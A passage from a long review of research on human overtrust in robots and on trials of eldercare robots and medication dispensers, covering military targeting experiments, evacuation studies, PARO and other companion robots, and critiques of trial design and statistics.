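To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does, and told them that letting enemies go would also lead to innocent deaths. In its opening speech, the robot called itself fallible and told participants that the decisions were up to them. It agreed with the participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, without analysing the pictures and regardless of who was right. Participants did not find out during the game whether an answer had been correct.

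When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they usually gave way.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifications reversed when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on killing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
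| Final answers that were right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The second group was more varied than the first and twice as old on average (42 versus 21), so the result does not depend on the participants being students.

Giving the robot a body or a face made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid and the others saw it projected at the same size, and the two groups gave way about equally often. In the second, people reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a motionless device that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same device when it only displayed its verdict as text. One might expect a much larger effect from Hancock and colleagues' pooled experiments, where a robot's attributes raised stated trust by nearly half a standard deviation. Holbrook and colleagues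 suggest that people consider whether a machine suits the task, and sorting photographs doesn't require a face. People who thought the robot was more intelligent did give way more often.

People who first thought they had seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who first thought they had seen enemies, so the faulty robot dissuaded people from attacking more easily than it persuaded them to attack. This is somewhat reassuring for civilians near the target, but an army that spares real attackers because of a faulty robot endangers other people.

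Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. The task tests memory for symbols and does not resemble real target identification. They used pilot tests to adjust its difficulty so that people would be unsure of their answers but not completely lost, which leaves plenty of room for a robot to sway them. The participants had no military training, and the game was not particularly stressful.

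### When it pays to give way

Nobody told the participants that the robot was guessing, so giving way may have been a reasonable bet. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that a person is right with probability h and a robot with probability r, and that their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways. Either the robot is right and the person is wrong, which has probability r(1 − h), or the person is right and the robot is wrong, which has probability h(1 − r). So when they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is:

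r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

For a person who is right 72% of the time, like the average participant in the first experiment, the formula gives these figures:

| Robot's accuracy (r) | Chance that the robot is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |

Holbrook's robot is the one with an accuracy of 0.50. Someone who always gave way to it would be right in 28% of disagreements, and someone who never did would be right in 72%. The participants gave way a little more than half the time and ended up at 54%. Giving way makes a person more accurate only if r is greater than h. (This rule holds even if the two make some of the same mistakes, although the exact figures then change.)

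A robot's agreement can also mislead people. If the robot is guessing, its agreement doesn't make the person any more likely to be right. Yet participants' confidence rose by 16 points on average when the robot agreed with them, and fell by about 9 points when it disagreed and they kept their answer.

The decision to follow a robot should depend on more than its accuracy, because one mistake can be much worse than the other. Suppose an operator needs to be 98% sure that she has found enemies before she fires, as in the earlier example. She has seen civilians, but a robot with 90% accuracy reports enemies. The robot is probably right, but a 78% chance of enemies is far too low for her to fire.

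In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those beliefs, it made sense for them to defer to the robot, but they were wrong to believe in its ability without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues think that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but twelve rounds are too few for that. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot is right 90% of the time, they would disagree in about four rounds out of twelve, and in six or more about one time in six. Six disagreements should therefore have made people only somewhat suspicious.

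### Following a robot that has already failed

Holbrook's participants never caught the robot in a mistake, but some people in an earlier experiment saw a robot fail before they had to decide whether to follow it. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary task, which it did well for half of them and badly for the others. They then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered to lead the way out. Everybody followed it, even those it had led in circles a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), that his team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them.

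Some participants followed the robot even though they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In the team's earlier on-screen experiments, however, people had not followed a faulty robot. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that feeling in danger may make people trust a robot more, perhaps because they can share the responsibility with it. Another possible explanation is that volunteers in a university experiment assume the organisers would not let them get hurt.

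Later work supports the findings of the staged-fire experiment, though much of it involves the same researchers. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more inclined to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), a summary of a talk, again concludes that people rely on robots when they should not. Alan Wagner worked on the staged fire, the simulated evacuation and Holbrook's experiments, so a replication by a group unconnected to him would add a lot.

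A faulty robot can also keep its influence over people in a living room. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants meet a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. The faults changed people's opinion of the robot but made little difference to whether they did what it asked.

This is a reason to distinguish trust from reliance, as Lee and See do. A resident who complains that her robot is hopeless may still take whatever tablet it hands her, though her complaints may lead her daughter to think she is wary of it.

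### A pet feeder that worked for three weeks

The robots in these experiments failed early or often, but a product on sale usually works. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people, mainly students and people with an academic background, to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a boring drive to a village, where they could check whether the cat had eaten and call relatives if it had not. The cat would die unless somebody stepped in after the second missed meal. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

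| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the feeder (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 imaginary cats, 64 died. Checking every other day would have saved them all, because a check would have fallen on the first or second day of the failure. That means three or four checks a week, which is about how often people checked in the first week but not in the third.

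Participants had less evidence of the feeder's reliability than they probably thought. A feeder that fails on one day in ten has about an 11% chance of running for 21 days without a fault. Even a feeder that deserved a trust score of 7.8 would have needed checking, because a cat can die within three days. A care home takes a similar risk if it stops its bathroom rounds after a few good months with a fall detector. How often staff should check depends on both how good the detector seems and how long a resident can safely lie on the floor.

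Before the trip, Ullrich and colleagues had shown some people a video of the robot botching a meal and others one of it succeeding. The gap between the groups was large at first (3.5 against 6.5), but shrank after one week of good service (6.8 against 7.6). The effect of bad customer reviews faded even faster. Neither the videos nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

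The researchers treat a skipped check as a sign of trust, which is debatable. Some people may have skipped it because they wanted to see the jungle and the cat was not real. But care staff also have more attractive things to do than check on a machine that nearly always works, so the temptation to skip a check is realistic.

### People who know a little about AI, and soldiers who resist it

People also differ in how readily they follow a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (preprint 2023, journal article 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied people in nine countries who made decisions in an imaginary military scenario with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more experience showed automation bias, which levelled off among the people who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare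 this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People's decisions also depended on how hard the task was and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

If this is right, a short introductory course could do harm by making wary staff overconfident, but a longer one might help. A similar experiment in May 2025 involved 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in military personnel. He added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces.

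The best evidence on serving soldiers points in the opposite direction from Holbrook's. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments tested how a close replica of an army's decision-support system for targeting affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially where an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage.

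The two results may differ because people had different levels of confidence in themselves. Holbrook's participants had a shaky memory of a picture that had flashed past, and they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Soldiers may have more faith in their own judgement. A fact-checking experiment by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) supports this explanation. People paid too little attention to an AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated how well they could judge claims on their own and less because they underrated the AI. The stakes may matter too, since the soldiers were most reluctant when an attack endangered more civilians.

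But algorithm aversion is not necessarily undertrust. An officer may be right to refuse a recommendation to bomb a crowded street even if the software is usually correct, because of how many people a mistake would kill. We can't conclude that the soldiers trusted the system too little without knowing how accurate it was in those cases. Automation bias is still a risk for armies despite the soldiers' reluctance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines it using real air-defence accidents, including those of Patriot missile crews.

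### A medication error and a robot's arm

Few of these participants were old. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) reviews two experiments with older adults. In one, a robot made a mistake with medication. Participants liked the robot when it acted kindly and touched them, but the mistake significantly reduced their trust no matter how warmly it behaved. The more they trusted the robot, the more willing they were to have one at home.

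This is encouraging because it suggests that a robot's charm does not stop older people from taking a dangerous error seriously. But the finding concerns trust, and in Salem's experiment people's opinion of the robot changed while their behaviour hardly did. We therefore don't know whether the older adults would have taken the next tablet. They also knew that the robot had made a mistake, whereas a resident who takes nine tablets a day may not notice that one is the wrong colour.

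In the other experiment, a robot gave older adults advice about dietary supplements and then about medicines. People trusted it less when it moved on to medicines if it had only described the supplements, but kept trusting it if it had recommended particular ones. Masala and Giorgi suggest that recommendations make a robot seem more expert. That is a worrying basis for trust, since confidently recommending a vitamin doesn't show that a robot knows anything about heart tablets.

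A resident who walks with a robot also has to trust it with her balance. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had 24 people aged 68 to 88 walk along a ten-metre stretch of hospital floor beside a wheeled humanoid robot. Each person tried four ways of walking with it and rated them.

| Contact with the robot | Trust (1–5) | Overall rating (1–10) |
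|---|---|---|
| None | 4.29 | 8.62 |
| Hand on its wrist | 4.75 | 8.46 |
| Arms linked | 4.17 | 7.42 |
| Forearm resting on its forearm | 4.46 | 8.92 |

Leven and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that older adults disliked linking arms with the robot. They give less support to the researchers' broader conclusion that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to no contact, since walking without contact got a higher overall rating than holding the robot's wrist. The researchers also treated closeness to the robot as a sign of trust and had usable distance measurements for 15 people. After adjusting for how close each kind of contact forces people to walk, they found that people kept further away with linked arms than in the other three conditions, which did not clearly differ from one another.

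Participants' heart rate barely rose (from 78 to 79 beats a minute, which could be chance). But one measure of skin sweating, a sign of stress, was higher with linked arms or a resting forearm than without contact, at least when the researchers compared it with sitting still. So the kind of contact people rated best may also have made them a little tense. They could have found the arm useful and still been nervous about leaning on it.

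For safety, an experimenter walked about two metres behind the robot and steered it by remote control, at no more than half a metre per second. Participants may therefore have been trusting her as much as the machine. The robot also never stumbled or stopped at the wrong moment, so the experiment can show whether older people find its touch pleasant, but not whether they would let go in time if it went wrong.

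### Ways to correct trust

A good correction to people's trust in a robot makes them follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. This is harder than raising or lowering trust overall, and many experiments don't test for it.

One approach is to show people what a robot cannot do. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, recommend training teams before a mission on how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They add that nobody yet knows whether this works best hours, days or weeks beforehand. The pet-feeder experiment suggests the timing matters a lot, because a week of success almost erased the effect of a bad demonstration. A care home that shows staff the blind spot in its bathroom sensor on the first day should probably show them again every month.

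Explanations made people in Nayyar's simulation more likely to follow the robot, and in "Black Box Warfare" they reduced soldiers' aversion to the software. This helps when the advice is good, but a plausible explanation may also persuade people to follow bad advice. Neither result shows that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Stating confidence could help with that. Suppose a robot displays how likely it is to be right in each case, and a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with it. By the formula above, the robot has an 88% chance of being right if it displays 95% confidence, but only a 32% chance if it displays 55%. So she should usually follow the robot in the first case and keep her own answer in the second. This works only if the robot is right in about 95% of the cases where it displays 95%, and likewise for other figures. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend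 this kind of check and extend it to physical contact. If a robot predicts with 95% certainty that its safety margin will stay above some level, the margin should fall below that level in at most 5% of test runs.

In their fact-checking experiment, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. A nurse who stops looking at the resident once the screen shows 95% confidence will not catch the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues propose letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and giving people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This would suit a fall detector that calls the nurse by itself when it is nearly sure. On a weapon, it would mean firing without human approval whenever the software was confident, and an experiment on fact-checking can hardly justify that.

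Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or giving the AI's advice only to people who ask for it. But their own participants had already answered once before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it, so answering first is not enough to prevent overtrust when people are unsure of their answer.

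Other researchers try to repair trust after a robot has failed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on a building site. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall and counted the bricks left in storage. As with the pet feeder, trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

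This recovery in trust is not obviously an improvement, because a robot that miscounts the bricks and apologises is no better at counting than before. Naderi and colleagues found that the recovery came mainly from people's answers about interaction and communication, while their belief in the robot's competence, sensibly, recovered only partly. Holbrook and colleagues mention a stranger result, in which people placed more trust in a robot that made a mistake and reacted to it with emotion than in a neutral robot that made no mistake. An apology is useful if it reports a fault that someone then repairs. Otherwise it may persuade a resident to rely again on a pill dispenser that is still broken.

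A robot's manner can affect how much people trust it even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles about a missing laboratory robot with the help of a small robot that had no hidden human operator. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected signs of frustration, while the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, but they didn't reliably solve the puzzles more accurately with it. The difference in trust also faded when the robot had trouble with spoken language. This was a small pilot study, and dropouts disturbed the random allocation. Still, the results suggest that a care home that chose robots by how much residents trusted them might get robots with a more encouraging manner that were no better at helping.

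Webb and Hunt argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand rather than as much as possible. Sometimes the team should "dampen" trust, for instance when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. Sometimes a person should take more control, so that the task needs less trust. If a robot has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave it, they want it to pass the decision to a human teammate. This seems wiser than an apology, because it reduces the damage if people's trust is misplaced.

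### Frail residents and soldiers under fire

Leven and colleagues accepted only people who were not frail, had no cognitive impairment and could walk unaided. This precaution was reasonable, but it excluded many of the people for whom a home might buy a walking robot. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember yesterday's mistake, so a demonstration of the robot's limits or an apology may have no effect on her. Someone who cannot stand without help may keep hold of the robot's arm whether or not she trusts it. Questionnaires are also a weak tool here. Webb and Hunt point out that people can understand the same word in different ways, and a person with dementia may not follow the question.

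The experiments don't agree on whether soldiers are likely to trust a machine too much or too little. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more likely to treat a machine as a human teammate and to trust it, because resisting that tendency takes mental effort. The difference between the results of Robinette's staged fire and his team's earlier tests on a screen fits this idea. But the Israeli soldiers, who were not under attack, became more reluctant to follow the software as the possible harm to civilians grew. A soldier with a rocket coming towards her has a few seconds to decide and a strong reason to hope the machine is right, and no experimenter can ethically reproduce those conditions.

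Many soldiers and rescue workers will also have much less time with a robot than laboratory participants do. Webb and Hunt expect emergency teams to meet unfamiliar robots on the day they need them and to form what researchers call "swift trust", which is based on stereotypes, certificates and past dealings with the robot's supplier. A firefighter in that position cannot calibrate her trust by watching the robot, so the accuracy of her trust is limited by how well others tested it beforehand.

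## Randomised trials of robots in eldercare

A fair way to test a care robot before trusting it is to choose by lot which old people get it and which don't. Suppose a home lends a robot seal to its ten loneliest residents, and a month later they are less lonely. The seal may have helped, but people at their loneliest often feel better a month later anyway, and the staff may have picked residents they thought would like it. If the home instead draws lots among twenty lonely residents to decide who gets the seal, both groups should recover on their own to about the same extent. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from something only one group got, which may not be the robot.

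Randomised trials of robots in eldercare last for weeks, compared with minutes for a laboratory session. Some also include people with dementia, whom Leven and colleagues left out of their walking experiment.

### A seal, a talking companion and a parrot

PARO is a robotic baby seal that moves its flippers and makes sounds when stroked or spoken to. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested whether it helps people with dementia when staff mostly leave them alone with it. In six Japanese group homes, care workers put the seals on a table in the day room for an hour, with one seal for every four or five participants. They announced that PARO had arrived, then stepped in only if someone needed help reaching it or didn't share it. The homes were assigned by lot to do this either once or three times a week,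 and none went without a robot. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2025), in *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times*, summarised what appears to be the same trial for a conference, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

BOCCO emo is a small humanoid robot that people talk to at home. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, lent it to people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. Their average age was 82, and 94% of those who finished were women. The robot greeted them, set quizzes and reminded them about meals and medicine. But when they told it about their day, human operators working in shifts around the clock wrote its replies. Relatives could also send messages through it. The comparison group got nothing until the trial was over.

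PIO is a robot parrot with a built-in tablet for mental exercises. In *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, Lim and Oh (2025) tested it with people with mild to moderate dementia at two day centres in Daegu, South Korea. Twice a week, a researcher and two assistants led groups of fewer than ten people, each with their own robot. Over twelve sessions, the participants hatched PIO from an egg, fed it, taught it words and took it shopping. The comparison group received its usual care.

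The table shows how much more the robot group changed than the comparison group. For PARO, it compares three sessions a week with one. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| Robot and length | Randomised (analysed) | Outcome and scale | Difference | p |
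|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARO, 1 month | 92 (85) | Severity of symptoms, 0–36 | −2.0 | 0.068 |
| PARO, 1 month | 92 (85) | Burden on carers, 0–60 | −3.3 | 0.030 |
| BOCCO emo, 4 weeks | 73 (68) | Loneliness, 20–80 | −3.1 | 0.03 |
| PIO, 6 weeks | 74 (66) | Cognition, 0–30 | +3.8 | under 0.001 |
| PIO, 6 weeks | 74 (66) | Depression, 0–15 | −0.5 | 0.56 |

Few people dropped out, and the robot group did significantly better on three of the five outcomes. It did not do significantly better on the other two, symptoms and depression, which both concern how the old people themselves were doing.

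### Other explanations for the gains

PIO, a robot parrot, has the largest effect on cognition in the table. But the people who got it also had ten hours of exercise, singing, drawing and memory games with three researchers, and the comparison group had none of this. A fairer test would give both groups the same sessions and only one of them the robot. Participants got better at giving the date and at language tasks, but their recall of words did not improve significantly more than the comparison group's. The programme included finding the right words for various situations, so practice may explain some of the gain.

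The same problem affects the BOCCO emo trial. A person wrote the robot's replies, and participants exchanged messages with it five or six times a day on average, so for four weeks they had a sympathetic stranger to talk to at any hour. An ordinary telephone service might have helped as much. One woman of 90 found it reassuring that talking to BOCCO felt like talking to a person. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to fully automated robots too, because people in other studies have described similar experiences with them. That reason is weak, because a robot that composes its own answers is a different treatment and would need its own trial.

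The effect on loneliness was also smaller than Murayama and Takase had hoped. They planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they took from an earlier PARO trial and thought would be meaningful. They found a difference of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9, which is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as 7. They suggest that Japanese people may be more inclined to suppress feelings such as loneliness, or that robots do more for people in care homes than for those living independently. Another possibility is that the robot doesn't help very much. The trial is slightly reassuring for anyone who fears, as the Sparrows do, that robots will replace human company. Participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives both before and after, although four weeks is a short time for relatives to start staying away.

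Drug trials guard against wishful thinking by giving everyone pills that look identical, so nobody knows who has the real one. This is nearly impossible with a robot. Lim and Oh call their trial double-blind and report that participants did not know which group they were in, but this is hard to believe of those who had just spent six weeks raising a parrot. The assistants who tested the participants did not know their groups, which is a real safeguard. In Tokyo, participants rated their own loneliness after borrowing a robot for free for weeks. They filled in the questionnaires themselves, but staff of SECOM, a company that helped provide the service, delivered them.

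In the PARO trial, the researchers who collected the scores did not know how often each home used the seals, but the care staff who gave the scores did. Staff may have rated residents more kindly after a month of effort with the robot. Or the burden may have fallen because the residents were busy for two more hours a week, and that would be useful to a home even if any absorbing toy could do the same.

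The two PARO groups also differed at the start. Symptoms averaged 8.5 points in the once-a-week homes and 5.4 in the others, and randomly assigning only six homes cannot reliably even out such differences. The researchers had aimed for 147 participants but stopped early because of Covid-19. They describe the two-point difference in symptoms as clinically meaningful and attribute its lack of statistical significance to the small sample. However, their margin of error implies that residents' scores varied about twice as much as in the pilot study they had used to calculate the sample size, so even 147 participants would probably have been too few to detect the size of effect they expected.

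PARO's developer, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper and is the technical director of the company Intelligent System. Inoue and colleagues state that he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data. This reduces the worry about bias but does not quite remove it, since he may still have influenced how the paper reported a main outcome that failed.

All three trials measured results as soon as the robot sessions ended. A new robot in the day room gives people something to talk about, so some of the benefit may have come from novelty, and nobody knows how much would have remained months later.

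### Pooled trials in dementia

In their meta-analysis *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count 15 studies with 705 participants, but these are 15 papers about nine trials. A Norwegian trial and an Australian trial account for three papers each.

The table gives the pooled differences between people who had a robot and people who had usual care. The differences are in standard deviations, except for anxiety, which is in points on a rating scale. I² estimates how much of the variation between results is due to real differences between trials rather than chance.

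| Outcome | Papers | Difference (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 4 | −0.36 (−0.56 to −0.17) | 0% |
| Anxiety | 2 | −1.93 points (−3.13 to −0.72) | 0% |
| Depression | 5 | −0.20 (−0.54 to 0.15) | 68% |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 5 | −0.09 (−0.35 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Cognition | 5 | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.26) | 0% |
| Quality of life | 3 | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41) | 66% |

The result for agitation is the most convincing. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a robot was calmer than about 64% of people without one. The result for anxiety comes from only 102 people. The pooled trials found no clear benefit for the other four outcomes, including cognition, which is a reason to try to replicate PIO's result.

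The trials' results varied most for depression. Programmes of 12 weeks or more reduced it by 0.68 standard deviations, while shorter ones had no noticeable effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that robots may work better the longer people use them, but trial length was not randomised, so the longer trials may have differed in other ways. Fan and colleagues judged that only one trial had a low risk of bias from participants and staff knowing who had the robot.

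A large Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, published in 2017, did more than most to isolate the effect of the robot itself. The review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* reports that the researchers enrolled 28 care homes and compared the robotic seal PARO with usual care and with a plush toy that looked like it. Residents spent 15 minutes alone with the seal or the toy on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. According to Inoue and colleagues, residents with PARO were more engaged and less agitated whether the robot was on or off. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from holding something soft and seal-shaped, and the robotics may add less than expected.

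Averages also hide people whom a robot helps little or harms. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, another review, reports that people with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from a ten-week PARO programme. The researchers recommended keeping PARO for residents with low or moderate agitation, so the people who most needed calming were the least likely to benefit. In a Spanish trial summarised in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, residents who exercised with the humanoid robot NAO became less apathetic than the comparison group, but their delusions and scores on a test of mental state got worse. The trial measured many outcomes, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but a home that tried NAO would still need to watch for delusions.

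### Machines that give out medicine

The robots in these trials comforted people, played word games with them or led exercises. None of them had to decide whether to call for help after a fall, halt a lift or dispense a tablet. BOCCO emo's medicine reminders came closest to a welfare decision, but somebody had programmed them in advance, and Murayama and Takase did not measure whether anyone took the medicine.

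Medicine dispensers make simple decisions about a person's welfare. They release a dose at a set time and repeat the alarm if the person doesn't take it, and some also alert a carer. They don't look much like robots, but their mistakes can matter more than those of a robotic seal.

In *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system*, Arain, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) report a six-month pilot trial in Calgary, Canada, with 50 people who took at least five medicines. The dispenser released each dose in a labelled pouch and sounded an alarm that grew louder until the user took it. A pharmacy could monitor this remotely. People with the dispenser took 98% of their doses on time, compared with 91% in the comparison group, who kept using their pill boxes and blister packs.

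These figures are less comparable than they look. The machine counted a dose as taken if somebody removed the pouch within two hours, whether or not the participant swallowed the tablets. The comparison group marked missed doses on a calendar and posted it to the researchers. Keeping the calendar may have reminded them to take their tablets, since their figure rose from 85% in the first week to 93% in the last. After week 14, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A third of the participants dropped out. The average age of all participants was only about 62, and the trial excluded anyone with moderate or severe cognitive impairment.

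*A randomized controlled efficacy study of the Medido medication dispenser* (Hannink, ter Brake and colleagues, 2019) tested whether helping people take their pills also improves their health. The participants were Dutch patients with Parkinson's disease, who often need many doses a day at exact times. If a patient does not respond to the Medido's signal, it sends a message to a carer. After six months, physical disability had improved by about 3 points more on a 100-point scale with the Medido than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality of life got slightly worse compared with the group without it.

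The 39 patients with more advanced disease did much better with the machine, by almost 15 points. This is promising, but they were one of eight subgroups the researchers examined. The analysis also left out 24 of the 111 people randomised: 19 in the Medido group who never started using it and 5 in the comparison group who missed their first visit. This partly undoes the randomisation, because people who give up on a machine before starting may well be more confused or more ill. The researchers relied on questionnaires about health and daily life, so their results do not show how often a message to a carer led anyone to act.

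An American trial tested whether a medicine-dispensing machine added to the benefit of help from nurses. *Cost Analysis of a Home-Based Nurse Care Coordination Program* (Marek, Stetzer and colleagues, 2014) studied older people who had difficulty managing their medicines. One group had usual care, a second had regular help from nurses and a plain box with a compartment for each dose, and a third had the same help from nurses and a dispensing machine, the MD.2. The machine can also notify a provider about a missed dose, according to a grant summary on Grantome. In an interview, *Home Based Nurse Care Coordination Improved Outcomes and Reduced Costs* (2014), Karen Dorman Marek reported that in a trial of 414 people, the groups with nurses did better than the usual-care group on depression, cognition, daily functioning and quality of life. The machine did not improve these outcomes further and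 added to the cost, so the plain box was better value.

If Marek and colleagues had only compared the machine plus nurses with usual care, the machine would have looked like a success. The trials of PIO and BOCCO emo have that design.

Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies, 11 of them randomised, in *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults*. Some of the studies tested pre-packed medicines rather than machines. They found no strong evidence of benefit for any outcome, but moderate evidence of benefit for blood pressure and long-term blood sugar. In one study, six people left early because they felt too closely watched.

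The people who most need a robot to remind them to take their tablets are often missing from this research. In a non-randomised Finnish study, for example, home care staff did not offer a medicine robot to clients with memory disorders.

None of these trials tested a fall detector, a lifting robot or a walking aid, all of which can do harm faster than a dispenser. *Effects of Monitoring Frailty Through a Mobile/Web-Based Application and a Sensor Kit* (2024) is a pilot randomised trial of home sensors for frail people, but the sensors are meant to help prevent gradual decline rather than to detect falls.

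### Average benefit and single decisions

Even a large, well-run trial that found a clear benefit would not show that a robot's individual decisions are reliable. Suppose a dispenser cuts missed doses from 9% to 2%, but releases the wrong pouch once in a thousand doses. A woman who takes medicine three times a day would be better off on average, but would get the wrong tablets about once a year. A trial that scored doses as Arain and colleagues did would count the wrong pouch as a success if she took it promptly. To find such errors, researchers would have to compare what the machine released with what the doctor prescribed.

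It is even harder to test how reliably a robot detects rare events. If BOCCO emo had contained a fall detector, and each of the 34 people who finished the trial with a robot fell twice a year, the group would have had about five falls in four weeks. A detector that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of falls in the long run, because a detector with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of falls, researchers would need to see it catch 59 out of 59, assuming that the falls are independent. At the same rate of falls, a four-week trial would need nearly 400 people to produce that many.

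A care home with 40 residents who fall that often would see 59 falls in about nine months. It could do the count itself, without randomisation, as long as staff kept making their rounds and recorded the falls the detector missed.

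## Robots in everyday use in care homes and private homes

Most of the trials ended within weeks or months, and the researchers then took their robots back. A care home that keeps a robot has to clean, repair and store it, and the novelty wears off for residents. Evidence about this longer-term use comes from observation of robots in use, surveys of care homes and the robots' own logs. It cannot isolate a robot's effect as well as randomised trials can, but it reveals problems that nobody would have thought to ask about in a trial.

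### A lifting robot that care workers rejected

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that was trying out the lifting robot Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper, which entertains residents. He watched how staff worked before, during and after the trial. He had already spent three months with the engineers who ran the national project to develop care robots.

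In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely, Wright explains that the staff rejected Hug, the lifting robot, perhaps more than either of the other two. It should have been the most welcome of the three, since staff in Japanese homes still lift residents by hand and over 80% of the care workers in this home reported back pain. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and thought it disrespectful to move old people around "like a piece of luggage", as one of them put it. The Sharkeys feared that people lifted by machines would feel like objects, and the staff here had the same worry for the residents.

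The care workers may have believed that Hug would lift a resident safely and still refused to use it, so their refusal was not necessarily undertrust. A manager who assumed that they were afraid it would drop someone might arrange a safety demonstration, which would not address their real objection.

The robots also created work, because staff had to clean, store, update and move them. Wright found that these chores tended to displace the skilled part of the job, talking to residents and getting to know them. The staff were not against technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

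A single home cannot show how common such reactions are, and Wright's account is mostly about staff. Some residents might prefer a machine to a tired carer with a bad back. Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, challenges the popular assumption that Japan must address its shortage of carers by either bringing in migrants or replacing carers with robots. The fieldwork casts doubt on this assumption because, if people have to look after the robots, buying more of them will not simply reduce the number of carers a home needs.

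### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

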